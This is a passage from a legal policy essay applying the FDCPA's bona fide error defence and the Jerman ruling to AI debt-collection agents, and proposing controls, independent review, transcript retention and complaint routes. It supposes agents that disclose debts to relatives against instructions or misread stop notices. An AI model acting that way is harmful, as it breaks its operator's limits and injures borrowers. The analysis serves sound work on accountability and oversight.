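Under section 1692k(c), a collector is not liable if it proves that the violation was unintentional and resulted from a genuine error, despite having procedures "reasonably adapted to avoid any such error". Operators of AI agents will often rely on this defence, because they rarely intend the violations their agents commit.

The U.S. Supreme Court narrowed the defence in 2010, in a case that began with a foreclosure. An Ohio law firm acting for the lender Countrywide notified the homeowner, Karen Jerman, that it would assume her debt was valid unless she disputed it in writing (Day Pitney's *Supreme Court: Legal Error Not A Defense To FDCPA Action*). Courts disagreed about whether a collector could require a written dispute. The trial court held that the firm couldn't, but excused the firm because it had made an honest mistake about the law.

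The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that outcome by seven votes to two. The Court held that ignorance of the law is not a good-faith mistake under the defence, according to SCOTUSblog's *Jerman v. Carlisle, McNellie, Rini, Kramer & Ulrich LPA*. The decision covers misreadings of the FDCPA and leaves open whether the defence applies to mistakes about other laws. A collector that is unsure what the Act requires can still protect itself by following a CFPB advisory opinion in good faith, even if a court later finds the opinion wrong.

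Applied to AI agents, *Jerman* separates some errors clearly and leaves others in doubt:

| What went wrong | Whether the defence should work |
|---|---|
| The lender's file gave an old address, so the agent called at 6 a.m. local time | Yes, if the operator had a sound way of checking addresses |
| The operator set the agent to call at 10 p.m., believing that the law allowed it | No, because this is a mistake of law |
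| The agent read "I refuse to pay" and decided that it wasn't a stop notice | No, although no person made the mistake |
| The agent mentioned the debt to a borrower's brother despite instructions not to | Only if the operator had good controls |

In the third case, Northfield could argue that it understood the Act and only the software got it wrong. But Northfield chose to leave a legal judgement to the software. If this argument were a valid defence, a collector could avoid *Jerman* by having a model interpret the Act instead of a lawyer.

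The fourth case is the hardest. Suppose Northfield's tests show that its agent reveals a debt in one of every thousand calls that a bystander answers. Nobody can predict which calls will fail, but Northfield knows that 100,000 such calls will produce about a hundred disclosures. If it uses the agent anyway, it has deliberately accepted those disclosures, even though it intended none of them. A court could reasonably excuse the error only if Northfield had done what it could to lower the rate.

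In *Jerman*, the U.S. Supreme Court thought the word "procedures" fitted regular, almost mechanical steps, such as internal controls that keep employees from contacting people at the wrong time of day. A prompt instruction not to mention debts is closer to a reminder than to a control. Controls include withholding the balance until the borrower has confirmed her identity, and code that blocks a call at 6 a.m. or an email to an address that fails Regulation F's checks.

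Some errors, such as a false statement about what happens if someone doesn't pay, will get past any fixed block. To catch them, an operator should have to test the agent before using it and after every change of model, have something other than the agent check a sample of its conversations, and fix any errors found. If testing were optional, an operator that never measured its error rate could claim more easily than a careful one that an error surprised it. An operator that has already seen an error shouldn't be able to rely on the same procedures when it happens again.

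Public descriptions of AI agents offer little guidance on such controls. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 research papers, technical documents and similar sources on agents. Only six clearly described a check before a consequential action, and only four described a checker that was clearly independent of the agent. A model's review of its own work didn't automatically count as independent. Developers may have better controls that they don't publish, but a court deciding what is reasonable would have few published examples to compare.

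There is a case for abolishing the defence for AI agents. The recipient suffers the same disturbance whether or not the operator was careful, and a company that saves money by using software could insure itself against the software's mistakes. But an operator that has to pay either way has less reason to show a court that its controls work. A compromise would keep the defence for the extra award of up to $1,000 but remove it for actual losses. A woman who loses her job because an agent told her manager about a debt would then recover her lost wages, however good the operator's controls were.

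### Proof and a way to complain

A recipient has to show what happened, but the operator usually holds the evidence. Few people keep a tally of calls they didn't answer. NCLC reviewed nearly sixty federal complaints from Regulation F's first six months, and some claimed that collectors called too often but did not allege more than seven calls in seven days.

Regulation F helps by making collectors keep evidence of whether they complied, from the start of collection until three years after the last activity on the debt. This is well beyond the one-year limit for suing. But the rule doesn't require collectors to create any records, so one that never records its calls has no recordings to hand over and may be better off in court as a result.

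AI agents already produce transcripts, so requiring operators to keep them would be an easy way to close that gap and would cost little. If an operator couldn't produce the transcript, a court could accept the recipient's account unless other evidence contradicted it. Deleting the server, as MJ Rathbun's operator did, would then hurt an operator's case.

Keeping records isn't enough if recipients can't get at them. Of the 63 sources that Shi and DiFranzo examined, 30 clearly showed that an agent's actions affected outsiders, and 37 clearly described logs or similar traces of what the agent did. Only one clearly described a way for an affected person to challenge an action and have it reviewed, and it concerned the design of AI systems in general, not a working agent. One researcher did most of the classifying, and many of the sources were papers with no reason to describe a complaints process.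 However, the researchers had chosen sources that described in detail how agents run.

They suggest that an outsider may need only a small part of the record: the action that affected them, the authority the agent claimed, the organisation responsible and a way to get a correction. A contact rule could provide this by requiring a reference number in every message. Ortiz could give Northfield the number and receive a transcript of the call, along with its time and the reason for it. She wouldn't see the agent's full log, which might contain other borrowers' details.

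She would also need somewhere to complain if Northfield ignored her. The CFPB sent 77 per cent of the debt collection complaints it received in 2024 to the companies concerned and referred another 18 per cent to other agencies. Someone pestered with compliments by an AI agent has no equivalent service. The FTC accepts reports from the public but doesn't resolve individual cases. An agency that could match a reference number to an operator could forward complaints about any AI agent in the same way, and would quickly see which operators attracted the most complaints.
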